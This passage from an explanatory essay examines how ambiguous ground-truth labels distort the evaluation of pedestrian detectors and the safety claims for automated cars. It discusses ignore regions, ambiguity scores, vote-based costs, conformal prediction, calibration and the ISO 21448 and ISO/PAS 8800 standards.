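An ignore region can also cause correct detections to be counted as errors. *Towards more reliable evaluation in pedestrian detection by rethinking "ignore regions"* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined detectors' false positives in crowds and found that many of them covered partly hidden pedestrians. The cause was a mismatch between the predicted and annotated boxes. Detectors always predict a box around the whole body. Annotators also box the whole body, including the hidden part, when the detector should find the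 pedestrian, but they box only the visible part of an ignored pedestrian.

Suppose a man stands behind a parked car, with only his head and shoulders showing. His whole body would fill a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the visible part fills the top 30 pixels. The benchmark's makers consider him too well hidden to count, so they put an ignore region around the visible part. Testers excuse a detection if more than half of its area is inside an ignore region. A good detector boxes the man's whole body, but only 30% of that box is inside the region, so the detection counts as a false positive, while a worse detector that misses him gets no penalty.

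The distortion therefore grows as detectors get better at finding people who are partly hidden. Li and colleagues changed the detectors to also predict a box for the visible part of each person, and compared that box with the ignore regions. They applied this to dozens of detection methods and report fewer misleading false positives. The change fixes the matching, but the evaluation still doesn't count the man behind the car as a pedestrian the detector should find.

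A filter on size and visibility can exclude pedestrians who are important to detect. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) shows a CityPersons image in which a group crosses the road right in front of the car. The standard test leaves out a pedestrian directly ahead because it considers only the height of the box and how much of it is visible.

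Filters also affect counts of labelling errors. Penquitt and colleagues compared their new labels with the originals in KITTI and found 22,710 missing objects, counting every object with at least 50% agreement among votes. When they counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall with at least 80% agreement, they found 961. Both counts are correct, but the stricter one leaves out small, clear objects as well as doubtful ones, so the 96% drop doesn't show how many of the missing objects were ambiguous.

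### Removing objects by an ambiguity score

An ambiguity score based on votes looks like a more principled filter than size or visibility. Schwirten and colleagues tried one out on EuroCity Persons. Their score starts from a question with three possible answers: is this a human being, yes, no or can't say? If n people answer, and n_yes, n_no and n_? of them choose each option, the score is

α = 1 − (1 − n_? / n) × 2 × |n_yes / (n − n_?) − ½|

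and α = 1 if everybody answers "can't say". Suppose seven of eleven people say yes, two say no and two can't say.

1. Among the nine who gave a definite answer, the share of yes is 7/9, or 0.778.
2. That is 0.278 away from an even split. Doubling it gives 0.556, on a scale where 0 means an even split and 1 means that everybody agrees.
3. Nine of the eleven gave a definite answer, so the result shrinks by 9/11, to 0.455.
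4. The score is 1 − 0.455 = 0.545.

The formula simplifies to one minus the larger side's lead as a share of all votes. Here the lead is five of the eleven votes, so the result is again 1 − 5/11 = 0.545.

Like the votes, the score doesn't distinguish a hard input from an ambiguous one. After a 6 to 5 vote, the woman at dusk and the shape behind the van both score 0.91. Klugmann and Kondermann criticise the score for giving the maximum of 1 to both an even split and a unanimous "can't say", although the second is much better evidence that the image doesn't contain the answer. They propose instead using the probability that an annotator either can't answer or gives a different answer from a second annotator who can. An even split on a yes-or-no question then scores 0.5, and only a unanimous "can't say" scores 1.

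EuroCity Persons has only one label per object, so Schwirten and colleagues could not count annotators' votes and instead used a model to predict how annotators would have answered. Earlier work had found such predictions accurate for this dataset, but the model may still predict disagreement about a figure that would not have confused people.

The researchers then trained a detector twice, once on all the training data and once without the objects that scored 0.65 or more. They tested both versions on the benchmark's full set of public validation images, and again after removing objects that scored above a threshold of 0.65 or 0.5. With eleven definite votes, the 0.65 threshold removes an object after a vote of 7 to 4, and the 0.5 threshold also removes one after a vote of 8 to 3.

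The detector trained on the pruned data had a lower log-average miss rate on most subsets of the test, whether or not the researchers had pruned the test images too. Its precision, the share of its detections that were right, also improved. The researchers examined individual errors and found that the ambiguous training objects had been contributing to false positives. Recall, the share of people found, fell slightly in every comparison, and it fell most for people who were 40% to 80% hidden. On that subset, the detector trained on all the data also had the lower miss rate.

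The explanation is that pruning by ambiguity also removes many objects that are hard to see. The share of objects tagged as heavily occluded rose with the ambiguity score, and the share of people more than 80% hidden peaked at a score of about 0.79, well above the pruning threshold. So the pruned training set had disproportionately few examples of heavily occluded people. Some of those images probably had a clear answer and could have helped train the detector. Schwirten and colleagues also suggest this.

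A detector can have a better overall score and still be worse for the van. The reported improvement is in F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Suppose, again with invented numbers, that precision rises from 80% to 86% while recall falls from 90% to 88%. F1 rises from 84.7% to 87.0%. For every 100 people, the detector now makes about 14 false detections instead of 22 or 23, and misses 12 people instead of 10. The losses used earlier were 1 for slowing down for nothing and 100 for driving on when someone is there. With those losses, about eight fewer false alarms would reduce the total loss by about 8, but two more missed people would increase it by 200.

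Pruning the test images improved every measure for both detectors, as expected, because it removes objects that detectors handle badly. In the worked example, suppose a threshold removed the 300 ambiguous objects along with 200 hard ones that account for 50 of the 70 hard errors. The measured failure rate would then be 29 / 9,500, or 0.31%, compared with the true determinate failure rate of 0.81%. Because the threshold would apply to successes and failures alike, it would not look like cheating.

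Schwirten and colleagues recommend looking at the objects before removing them, to check whether some property, such as being half hidden, is unusually common among them. If it is, they suggest collecting more such images or creating them artificially. Their experiment used only one detector and one score, and it supports the claim that ambiguous labels can harm training more strongly than the claim that a team can safely leave the same objects out of a test.

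### Other ways to score, and what they hide

A tester can keep ambiguous objects and change the scoring instead of removing them, for example by accepting both "frog" and "tadpole" for a tadpole with legs. This works well when there are many categories. But for an ambiguous yes-or-no question, both answers would be accepted, so the model can't be wrong.

In the worked example, accepting both answers gives 79 errors in 10,000, the low end of the range. But the ambiguous objects still count in the denominator, so a team could lower its error rate by testing on more of them. Another 10,000 ambiguous objects would cut the rate from 0.79% to 0.40%.

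EuroCity Persons has a related rule for riders. By default, detecting a cyclist as a pedestrian counts neither for nor against the detector. When Braun and colleagues penalised such detections, the log-average miss rate of their baseline detector rose from 9.4% to 11.0%. The cyclists then counted as false positives, so staying within the permitted number of false positives required a stricter confidence threshold, which made the detector miss more pedestrians.

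The lenient rule is a sensible way to treat the woman at the lights, but it also doesn't count an error when a detector reports a cyclist riding past as a pedestrian. Some of these confusions must have been determinate errors, because training the detector on riders as a separate category lowered the stricter figure from 11.0% to 10.3%. The lenient figure fell only from 9.4% to 9.3%, so a team that looked only at that figure would have seen almost no progress.

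Soft scores, such as Penquitt and colleagues' average similarity, measure how closely a model matches the shares of votes, but they can hide what the model would decide. Suppose all annotators agree on 100 plainly visible pedestrians, and one model gives each a 51% probability of being a person while another gives each 49%. The second model is only two percentage points further from the votes, but with a 50% threshold the first detects all 100 pedestrians and the second detects none.

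Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, keep the focus on decisions and give each error a cost. For an object with n_yes and n_no votes, the cost of a wrong answer is the size of

Δ = ln((n_yes + 1) / (n_no + 1))

The penalty for an error is ln 12, or 2.48, after an 11 to 0 vote and ln(7/6), or 0.15, after a 6 to 5 vote, about a sixteenth as much. The score, called the *normalized excess cost*, is the total penalty for the model's errors divided by the penalty for getting everything wrong. If all penalties are equal, it is the ordinary error rate.

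A simple classifier had an error rate of 5.3% and a normalized excess cost of 1.8% on a large collection of online comments that people had judged for toxicity, so most of its errors were on comments that had divided the annotators. On photographs of turkeys with possible injuries, the error rate was 6.7% and the normalized excess cost was 4.2%. Methods ranked almost the same on both scores, with a rank correlation of 0.95 or more. Using the costs in training did not consistently improve results.

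Vote-based costs work well if people agree on the hard objects. Suppose annotators in the worked example voted 11 to 0 on easy objects, 9 to 2 on hard ones and 6 to 5 on ambiguous ones. The normalized excess cost is then 0.56%, and halving the hard errors lowers it to 0.38%, a drop of about a third. But if the annotators hurried and also split 6 to 5 on the hard objects, the cost is 0.25%, and halving the hard errors lowers it by less than 10%. The plain count fell by 15%, so the cost score hides more of the improvement than the plain count does.

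Kang and Mussmann warn that people could use the label "low-cost" to excuse poor results on examples that are difficult because few annotators belong to the groups they concern. They recommend using a diverse pool of annotators and checking whether low agreement correlates with membership in a particular group.

Their method assumes that errors generally matter less when there is more disagreement. That is plausible for a borderline comment, but not for the shape behind the van, where a 6 to 5 vote gives an error almost no weight although a person may be standing there. Kang and Mussmann allow weights from other sources, and a car company would need them. If the weights were based on possible harm, the shape would be among the most important objects in the test.

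| Scoring rule | Before | After halving the hard errors | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 2.29% | 1.94% | How many errors the team could have avoided |
| Both answers accepted if ambiguous | 0.79% | 0.44% | Everything the model does with ambiguous objects |
| Vote-based costs, hard objects 9 to 2 | 0.56% | 0.38% | The number of errors, and the harm from ambiguous ones |
| Vote-based costs, hard objects 6 to 5 | 0.25% | 0.23% | Most of the hard errors as well |
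| Determinate failure rate | 0.81% | 0.45% | How the team sorted the objects, and the ambiguous ones |

Reporting the groups separately gives readers the most information, because they can work out most of the other figures from the separate counts. In the worked example, that means publishing the 9 errors on 9,000 easy objects, the 70 errors on 700 hard ones, and the 300 ambiguous objects with the model's answers on them. For the ambiguous objects, the report should show how often the model was confident and whether it reported a possible person, instead of an error rate.

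Feifel and colleagues show how much it can matter to count different kinds of failure separately. They used the outlines of people and objects in CityPersons to sort pedestrians into clearly visible ones near the car, clearly visible ones farther away, and three groups of partly hidden ones. Near pedestrians were at least 190 pixels tall, which puts them within about 22 metres, the distance a car needs for an emergency stop from 30 km/h. The researchers also separated false positives close to a real pedestrian from "ghost detections" with no pedestrian nearby, which they consider more disruptive for a car.

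They trained 44 detectors, eleven of each of four designs. On the standard test, the designs' average miss rates were 9.1%, 10.5%, 11.0% and 11.6%. For pedestrians near the car, with only ghost detections counted as false positives, the same designs averaged 1.6%, 2.8%, 2.2% and 1.9%. One design was best on both, but the other three reversed their order, so the runner-up on the standard test did worst near the car. Some of these differences are within the range of chance. Penquitt and colleagues found that detectors mostly kept their ranking when better labels replaced the old ones, so changing the labels may affect rankings less than changing which objects count.

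Separate figures are each based on fewer objects. The group near the car had only 348 pedestrians, and even at the lowest confidence threshold, seven of the 44 detectors each missed one, a miss rate of 0.29%.

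## How mixing the two distorts safety claims

A miss rate of 0.29% on pedestrians close to the car is far too high for a self-driving car. Its makers have to claim a much lower rate, and they need a much larger test to support that claim. Suppose a company claims that its detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and reports that it found all 30,000 pedestrians in a test.

If the true miss rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding all 30,000 pedestrians would be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. The chance would be smaller at any higher miss rate, so the company can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. If the company took 30,000 video frames of only 100 people, it has closer to 100 trials, and the limit is about 3%. If the system missed one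 pedestrian, the company would need a sample of about 47,000 to support the 1-in-10,000 claim.

Suppose that 0.3% of the inputs, or 90 shapes like the one behind the van, have no settled answer. Somebody labelled them "pedestrian" because the annotation tool required a label. Their share is 30 times the limit the company wants to claim. If the detector agrees with half of these labels and finds all of the other 29,910 pedestrians, the test still records 45 misses, or 0.15%.

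A detector that guessed on the 90 shapes would match every label only about once in 10²⁷ tests, so a perfect score on all 30,000 would need explaining. Perhaps someone removed the shapes, or the detector has learned the labellers' habits, or it reports a pedestrian whenever an input is ambiguous. The last of these could be what a car needs, but the score would then reflect caution and wouldn't show that the detector found 90 pedestrians. In all of these cases, the test supports the 1 in 10,000 limit only for determinate inputs.

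### Stating the claim in parts

The company can still make a useful claim about all its inputs if it splits the claim up and says what the car must do when there is no settled answer. Here the car must slow down, and it did so for all 90 shapes.

| Part of the claim | Test result | Limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Determinate failure rate | No misses on 29,910 inputs | About 1 in 10,000 |
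| Share of ambiguous inputs | 90 of 30,000 | About 0.36% |
| Failure to slow down for an ambiguous input | None on 90 inputs | About 3.3% |

The bottom row is weak evidence because it rests on only 90 trials. To show that the car fails to slow down for fewer than 1 in 10,000 ambiguous inputs, the company would need 30,000 ambiguous inputs. Only 0.3% of inputs are ambiguous, so it would have to collect 10 million inputs in total.

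The company can also combine the rows if it defines a failure for every input, counting a miss as a failure on determinate inputs and not slowing down as a failure on ambiguous ones. It then has 30,000 trials without a failure, and the rule of three gives a combined limit of 1 in 10,000. This is legitimate, but the company should also publish the separate rows, because readers can't tell from the combined figure that the limit for ambiguous inputs is 330 times looser than the one for determinate inputs.

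### What conformal prediction guarantees

Some developers use *conformal prediction* instead of counting failures after the fact. With this method, the model returns a set of labels for each image, and the set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least, say, 95% of the time. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure.

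1. Set aside 999 labelled images that the model has not trained on.
2. For each one, record the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. Sort these 999 numbers and find the 50th smallest. Suppose it is 0.12.
4. For a new image, return every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.12.

If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the probability the model gives its correct label is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It falls below the threshold in 50 of them, or 5% of the time. This holds for good and bad models alike, but a bad model returns larger sets.

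The guarantee is an average over all images, so a safety claim based on it may not hold for the ambiguous ones. If 0.3% of the images are ambiguous, a 95% guarantee can hold even if the sets are wrong for every one of them. A developer could ask for 99.99% instead, but that takes at least 9,999 calibration images. With fewer, the procedure has to return every possible label each time, which makes the sets useless.

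The guarantee also depends on what counts as the correct label, which in most datasets is the one that won a majority vote. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 in favour of "person" on each of the company's ambiguous inputs. The winning label is always "person", so a model that returns only "person" for these inputs satisfies a 99.99% guarantee. But the inputs make up 0.3% of the total, and 30% of the individual answers on them fall outside the model's prediction sets. That is 9 answers in 10,000, nine times what the guarantee seems to allow.

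Stutz and colleagues measured this gap on photographs of skin conditions. They had 1,949 test cases and 419 possible conditions, and several dermatologists had ranked the likely diagnoses for each case. They turned the rankings into weights. If a dermatologist ranked eczema first and psoriasis second, eczema would get a weight of 1 and psoriasis ½, rescaled to two thirds and one third. The researchers then calibrated a classifier for 73% coverage, counting only the condition with the highest total weight as correct. The resulting prediction sets covered only about 62% of the dermatologists' weight. One set left out melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, although experts had listed it.

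Their remedy is to draw ten labels at random for each calibration image, in proportion to the weights, and to calibrate on all of them. Average coverage then reached the 73% target, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The researchers could prove only 46% coverage for a 73% target, because the usual ranking argument fails when the calibration data contain ten copies of each photograph. Drawing a single label per image restores the full guarantee, but the result then depends more on which labels happen to be drawn. Another version sets aside some of the calibration images for a correction and comes very close to the full guarantee. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a different statistical tool, e-values, to the same problem.

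The larger sets describe more accurately what the dermatologists think, but they do not guarantee anything about the patients. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge this. Finding out what a patient really has would usually take invasive and expensive tests, so their guarantee covers the labels that experts would give. For the van, such a guarantee would cover what annotators would say about the shape, but not whether anyone is standing there.

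Like other measures built on votes, the method can't distinguish the shape from the woman at dusk, and disagreement about either one leads to more sets that contain both labels. On a yes-or-no question, a set with both labels is always right but gives the car no information. A company that relies on these sets still has to specify what the car does when a set contains both labels.

### Confidence scores that match the vote

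The same problem affects the confidence number that most models attach to a single answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Developers often correct an overconfident model by *temperature scaling*, which divides its raw scores by one number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With two possible labels, a temperature of 2 turns a confidence of 90% into 75%. Developers choose the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit the labels on a set of images.

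*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a small artificial example to show what happens when labels are majority votes. The data fell into three clusters, two of them clear. In the middle cluster, 70% of annotators would choose one label and 30% another, so the majority vote was always the first label. The researchers measured calibration error by sorting predictions into 15 confidence bands and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy.

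| | Error against the majority vote | Error against individual answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before temperature scaling | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| After temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |

The correction improved the model's score on the standard measure but made it worse at predicting what an annotator would say. Every voted label in the middle cluster was the same, so the best fit there was to be nearly certain. The fitted temperature was 0.62, and any temperature below 1 raises confidence.

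Tao and colleagues then used the photographs in CIFAR-10H, which have about 51 votes each. Temperature scaling on voted labels left a network with an error of 4.29% against individual answers. Fitting the temperature to the vote shares reduced this to 1.51%, and using one randomly chosen vote per image did about as well. A more flexible correction fitted to the vote shares reached 1.25%. On sentence pairs, each judged by 100 people, using the vote shares cut the error from 10.55% to 3.22%. The improvements were also large on two sets of skin images, but the researchers had simulated the disagreement with a table of which conditions doctors tend to confuse. The simulation treated every image of a condition as equally ambiguous, whereas real images of the same condition vary in how ambiguous they are.

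Tao and colleagues' claim that disagreement of this sort is irreducible uncertainty, not noise to be corrected, is too strong for CIFAR-10H. About 5% of all answers in it differ from the majority, so a network that was always certain and always agreed with the majority would have an error of about 5% by this measure. Some of those answers are surely slips by workers who were told to be quick, so part of the improvement comes from training the network to predict slips.

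A single temperature also lowers confidence on every image, clear or not. The voted labels led to a temperature of 2.03 and the vote shares to 3.18. With two labels, a raw confidence of 99.9% becomes about 97% at 2.03 and about 90% at 3.18. The model's confidence would fall as much for the woman in the dark coat as for the shape behind the van. The method makes the average confidence more accurate but doesn't identify the ambiguous images. Even an error of 1.25% is 125 times the company's limit of 1 in 10,000.

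### Requirements limited to what people can recognise

Another way to keep ambiguous inputs from distorting a safety claim is to leave them out of the requirement. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposes a contest that does this. Defenders submit a model that looks at a picture and answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers can inspect the model completely and submit any picture. They win if the model confidently gives the wrong answer for a picture that every human judge agrees is obviously a bird or obviously a bicycle. A model that goes undefeated for 90 days wins the main prize.

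A model loses if it makes a single confident error, so the requirement is much stricter than one based on average accuracy. Models can meet it only because the judges exclude pictures without a clear answer. A model also can't win by abstaining on everything, since it has to answer correctly on at least 80% of an ordinary test set.

Here people decide what is ambiguous, and the model's own uncertainty plays no part. But the judges see a picture after the model has misclassified it, and the defender may appeal their verdict. An appeals process that considers only failures could end up excusing them, like the reviewer who sorted a model's errors after the test. The judges' third option, "ambiguous / not obvious", covers hard inputs as well as ambiguous ones. A judge who had to look twice at the woman at dusk could reasonably call her "not obvious", and the model's error would not count. This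 is harmless in a contest about birds and bicycles, but in a car, the requirement is meant for pedestrians like her.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, set a better boundary for road safety by requiring that a change to an image shouldn't affect the software if it doesn't affect what people recognise in the image. To make this testable, they chose eight changes that can cause trouble for a camera, including frost, blur, low contrast and different brightness. They scored the size of each change from 0 to 1 by estimating how much visual information the image had lost. About 2,000 people then tried to recognise cars in the altered images, which showed how large a change people could tolerate.

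For frost, the limit was 0.84. Up to that level, the software's accuracy on frosted images must be no lower than on the originals. A separate rule requires it to keep giving the same answers, right or wrong, up to 0.91. The requirements don't apply beyond these limits. The researchers can generate as many frosted images as they like within the limits and check a model automatically. They did this for 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that existing robustness tests had missed, because those tests use changes too small for people to notice.

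This keeps hard images in the test as long as people can still recognise what they show. The rule works on averages, though, so it doesn't sort individual images. A patch of frost that covers a distant pedestrian removes all the evidence about her, yet it may hardly change the measure, which covers the whole picture. The limits also depend on the people and the conditions of the experiment, so a company that showed its volunteers each image only briefly would get an easier requirement. Human performance is also only a minimum, since a car with a radar might reasonably have to detect people whom nobody could see in the camera image.

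### Whether exclusion hides the dangerous cases

Any requirement that covers only determinate inputs is open to the objection that it leaves out the situations most likely to kill someone. Poor light, distance and parked vans make pedestrians ambiguous and streets dangerous.

If the evidence gives each of the 90 ambiguous shapes an even chance of being a person, about 45 of them are people. The company's claim allows the detector 3 misses in 30,000 determinate inputs. The ambiguous shapes the company set aside could therefore contain 15 times as many people as the claim allows the detector to miss.

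The true number is probably higher, because a test of missed pedestrians includes only objects labelled "pedestrian". Labellers who can't tell whether a shape is a person will label about as many "not a person", and the test leaves those out. Another 45 people would be among them. To measure the ambiguous share properly, the company has to look for doubtful shapes under both labels.

Excluding ambiguous inputs therefore doesn't answer the objection by itself. It does much better if the company defines what counts as ambiguous before anyone runs the system and specifies what the car must do in those cases. A tester who can't say whether the detector was right about the shape can still say whether the car slowed down enough to stop before reaching it, so the test can include the excluded inputs by checking the car's response instead.

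The required action needs conditions of its own. A car that crawled past everything would pass, so the company also has to limit how often the car slows down for clear roads and plainly visible rubbish bags. The 80% rule in the bird and bicycle contest has the same purpose. The action must also be safe, because braking hard on a motorway for a faint shape can cause the collision it was meant to prevent. The car often needs to be cautious only for a moment, since the next frames may show what the shape is.

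A more serious difficulty is that annotators sorted the test images in advance, with as much time as they needed, while the car has to act without their labels, using its own uncertainty estimates. Those estimates are unreliable, so a car might classify the shape as a bag with 99% confidence and drive on. The requirement should therefore count driving on as a failure whenever the annotators labeled the image ambiguous, regardless of the detector's confidence.

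Slowing down may be the wrong requirement when the category is unsettled. Whether a cyclist waiting at the lights counts as a pedestrian or a rider, the car needs to leave room for them to step off the bicycle or ride away when the signal changes. Slowing down for a man pictured on the side of a bus is a false alarm.

### Remedies aimed at the wrong cause

A claim that mixes hard and ambiguous inputs can also lead the company making it to spend money on the wrong thing. Suppose the company sees 45 misses in its test and responds by collecting more images of the same kind. With 3 million inputs instead of 30,000, it would have about 9,000 ambiguous shapes and 4,500 apparent misses. It would know the miss rate more precisely, but the rate would still be 0.15%. Training on the extra images wouldn't help, because each one lacks the same evidence.

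In their calibration experiments, Tao and colleagues varied the number of images used to fit the temperature. With voted labels, the error on CIFAR-10H stayed about the same however many images they used, but with the individual answers, about 250 images brought it below 2%. Collecting more votes per image slightly worsened the results of the method that uses only the winning label. The useful information was in the minority answers, which voting discards.

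A team can also make the opposite mistake and accept a weakness that it could have fixed. In the frost experiment, for example, ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, failed to recognise cars in three of the altered images that Hu and colleagues show, although people have no trouble with them. A team that looked only at the model's low confidence on such pictures might conclude that bad weather makes images uncertain and record the failures as a limit of camera sensing. That conclusion would be wrong, because people can recognise the cars in the same images. Better training or a better network might fix the failures.

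This mistake is more dangerous because a team will usually notice a wasted data budget in its accounts, but may never re-examine a weakness it has labeled irreducible. It can also make a safety claim look stronger, since the determinate failure rate excludes misses on inputs the team calls ambiguous.

| Cause of the errors | Remedy that misses it | Remedy that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard input | Accepting the errors as a limit of the sensor | Better training data or a better network |
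| Missing evidence | More single frames from the same camera | Another sensor or more time, and caution until then |
| Unsettled category | A sharper camera, or more votes under the same guide | A decision about the category |

Some errors need two remedies. A better detector will let the car recognise the woman at dusk from farther away, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the company needs a better camera.

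### What the standards for road vehicles cover

A carmaker would normally make such claims under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization. It covers hazards that arise even though no part of the car is broken. A typical source is a camera system that fails to perceive its surroundings correctly. The standard attributes such hazards to *functional insufficiencies*, which can be in either specification or performance.

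This distinction fits two of the three street cases well. If the labelling guide doesn't cover a cyclist with one foot on the ground, the specification is incomplete. If the detector misses the woman at dusk, its performance is insufficient. The van fits less neatly, because the camera and the detector may work as designed and the car still can't determine what is there. It is probably most useful to treat the specification as insufficient, because it requires a decision that one camera can't support and doesn't provide for a cautious response. That makes the missing evidence a problem for the designers to address.

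ISO (2022) also defines a fallback in which the driver or the system either continues driving or brings the car to a "minimal risk condition". It applies after a failure, when the car or driver detects a functional insufficiency, or when potentially hazardous behaviour appears. But a fallback that depends on detection won't start if the detector is confidently wrong about the shape. The withdrawn 2019 edition covered the opposite risk in an annex on setting and validating an acceptable false alarm rate for automatic emergency braking.

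ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), calls for an *acceptance criterion* that represents the absence of unreasonable risk, but it doesn't prescribe a figure like 1 in 10,000. One of its examples is an accident rate per kilometre taken from traffic statistics. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) discusses how engineers get from such a criterion to *validation targets*, the values they test against.

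In this invented example, a company arrives at its 1 in 10,000 by accepting one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million kilometres. Its cars meet a pedestrian in their path once every 100 kilometres, or 100,000 times over that distance. If one miss in ten leads to a collision, the detector may miss 10 of the 100,000, or 1 in 10,000. But if 0.3% of the encounters are with ambiguous shapes that are people half of the time, the cars meet 150 such people over the same distance. If the cars drove on every time and hit one in ten of these people, the ambiguous encounters alone would cause 15 collisions. An error rate that leaves them out can therefore be correct even though they cause 15 times as many collisions as the company accepts.

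An average can also hide a bad result in particular conditions. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on lidar object detection, points out that ISO 21448 refers to *performance targets* for parts of a system without defining the term. It also found no earlier work on whether a system that meets a target under one condition meets it under another. If 300 of the company's 30,000 pedestrians appeared at dusk, a perfect score on those 300 supports a limit of only 1% at dusk, a hundred times looser than the headline figure.

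ISO has since published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), a specification for machine learning in cars that extends ISO 21448. One section covers deriving safety requirements "to manage uncertainty", and another covers refining the definition of the input space, the range of situations the software has to handle. The August 2024 draft lists confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification among the measures developers can take. However, ISO says AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so the document gives principles and each project has to build its own argument.

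That leaves much for the carmaker to decide. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken the risk criterion for the whole vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. The paper disputes this for level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) likewise describes completed safety analyses and system-level requirements as a precondition for starting the process. This matters here because, in the invented calculation, the ambiguous encounters drop out during the step that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes is already done.

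No heading in the specification's table of contents mentions reference labels or disagreement between annotators. Both would fit in the chapter on data, which covers the safety analysis, requirements, verification and maintenance of datasets. A company could require there that annotators sort inputs before a test, and that it keep every vote. The whole safety claim depends on the rule for what counts as ambiguous. That rule is an assumption, and the draft's example of a safety argument includes a way to attach evidence to assumptions.

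The carmaker's own vehicles could supply some of that evidence. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the inputs that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends for deriving safety requirements include insufficiencies found during operation. A car that passes the van detects a second later what was behind it. If the company kept those recordings, it could count how many of the doubtful shapes were people instead of assuming that half were.
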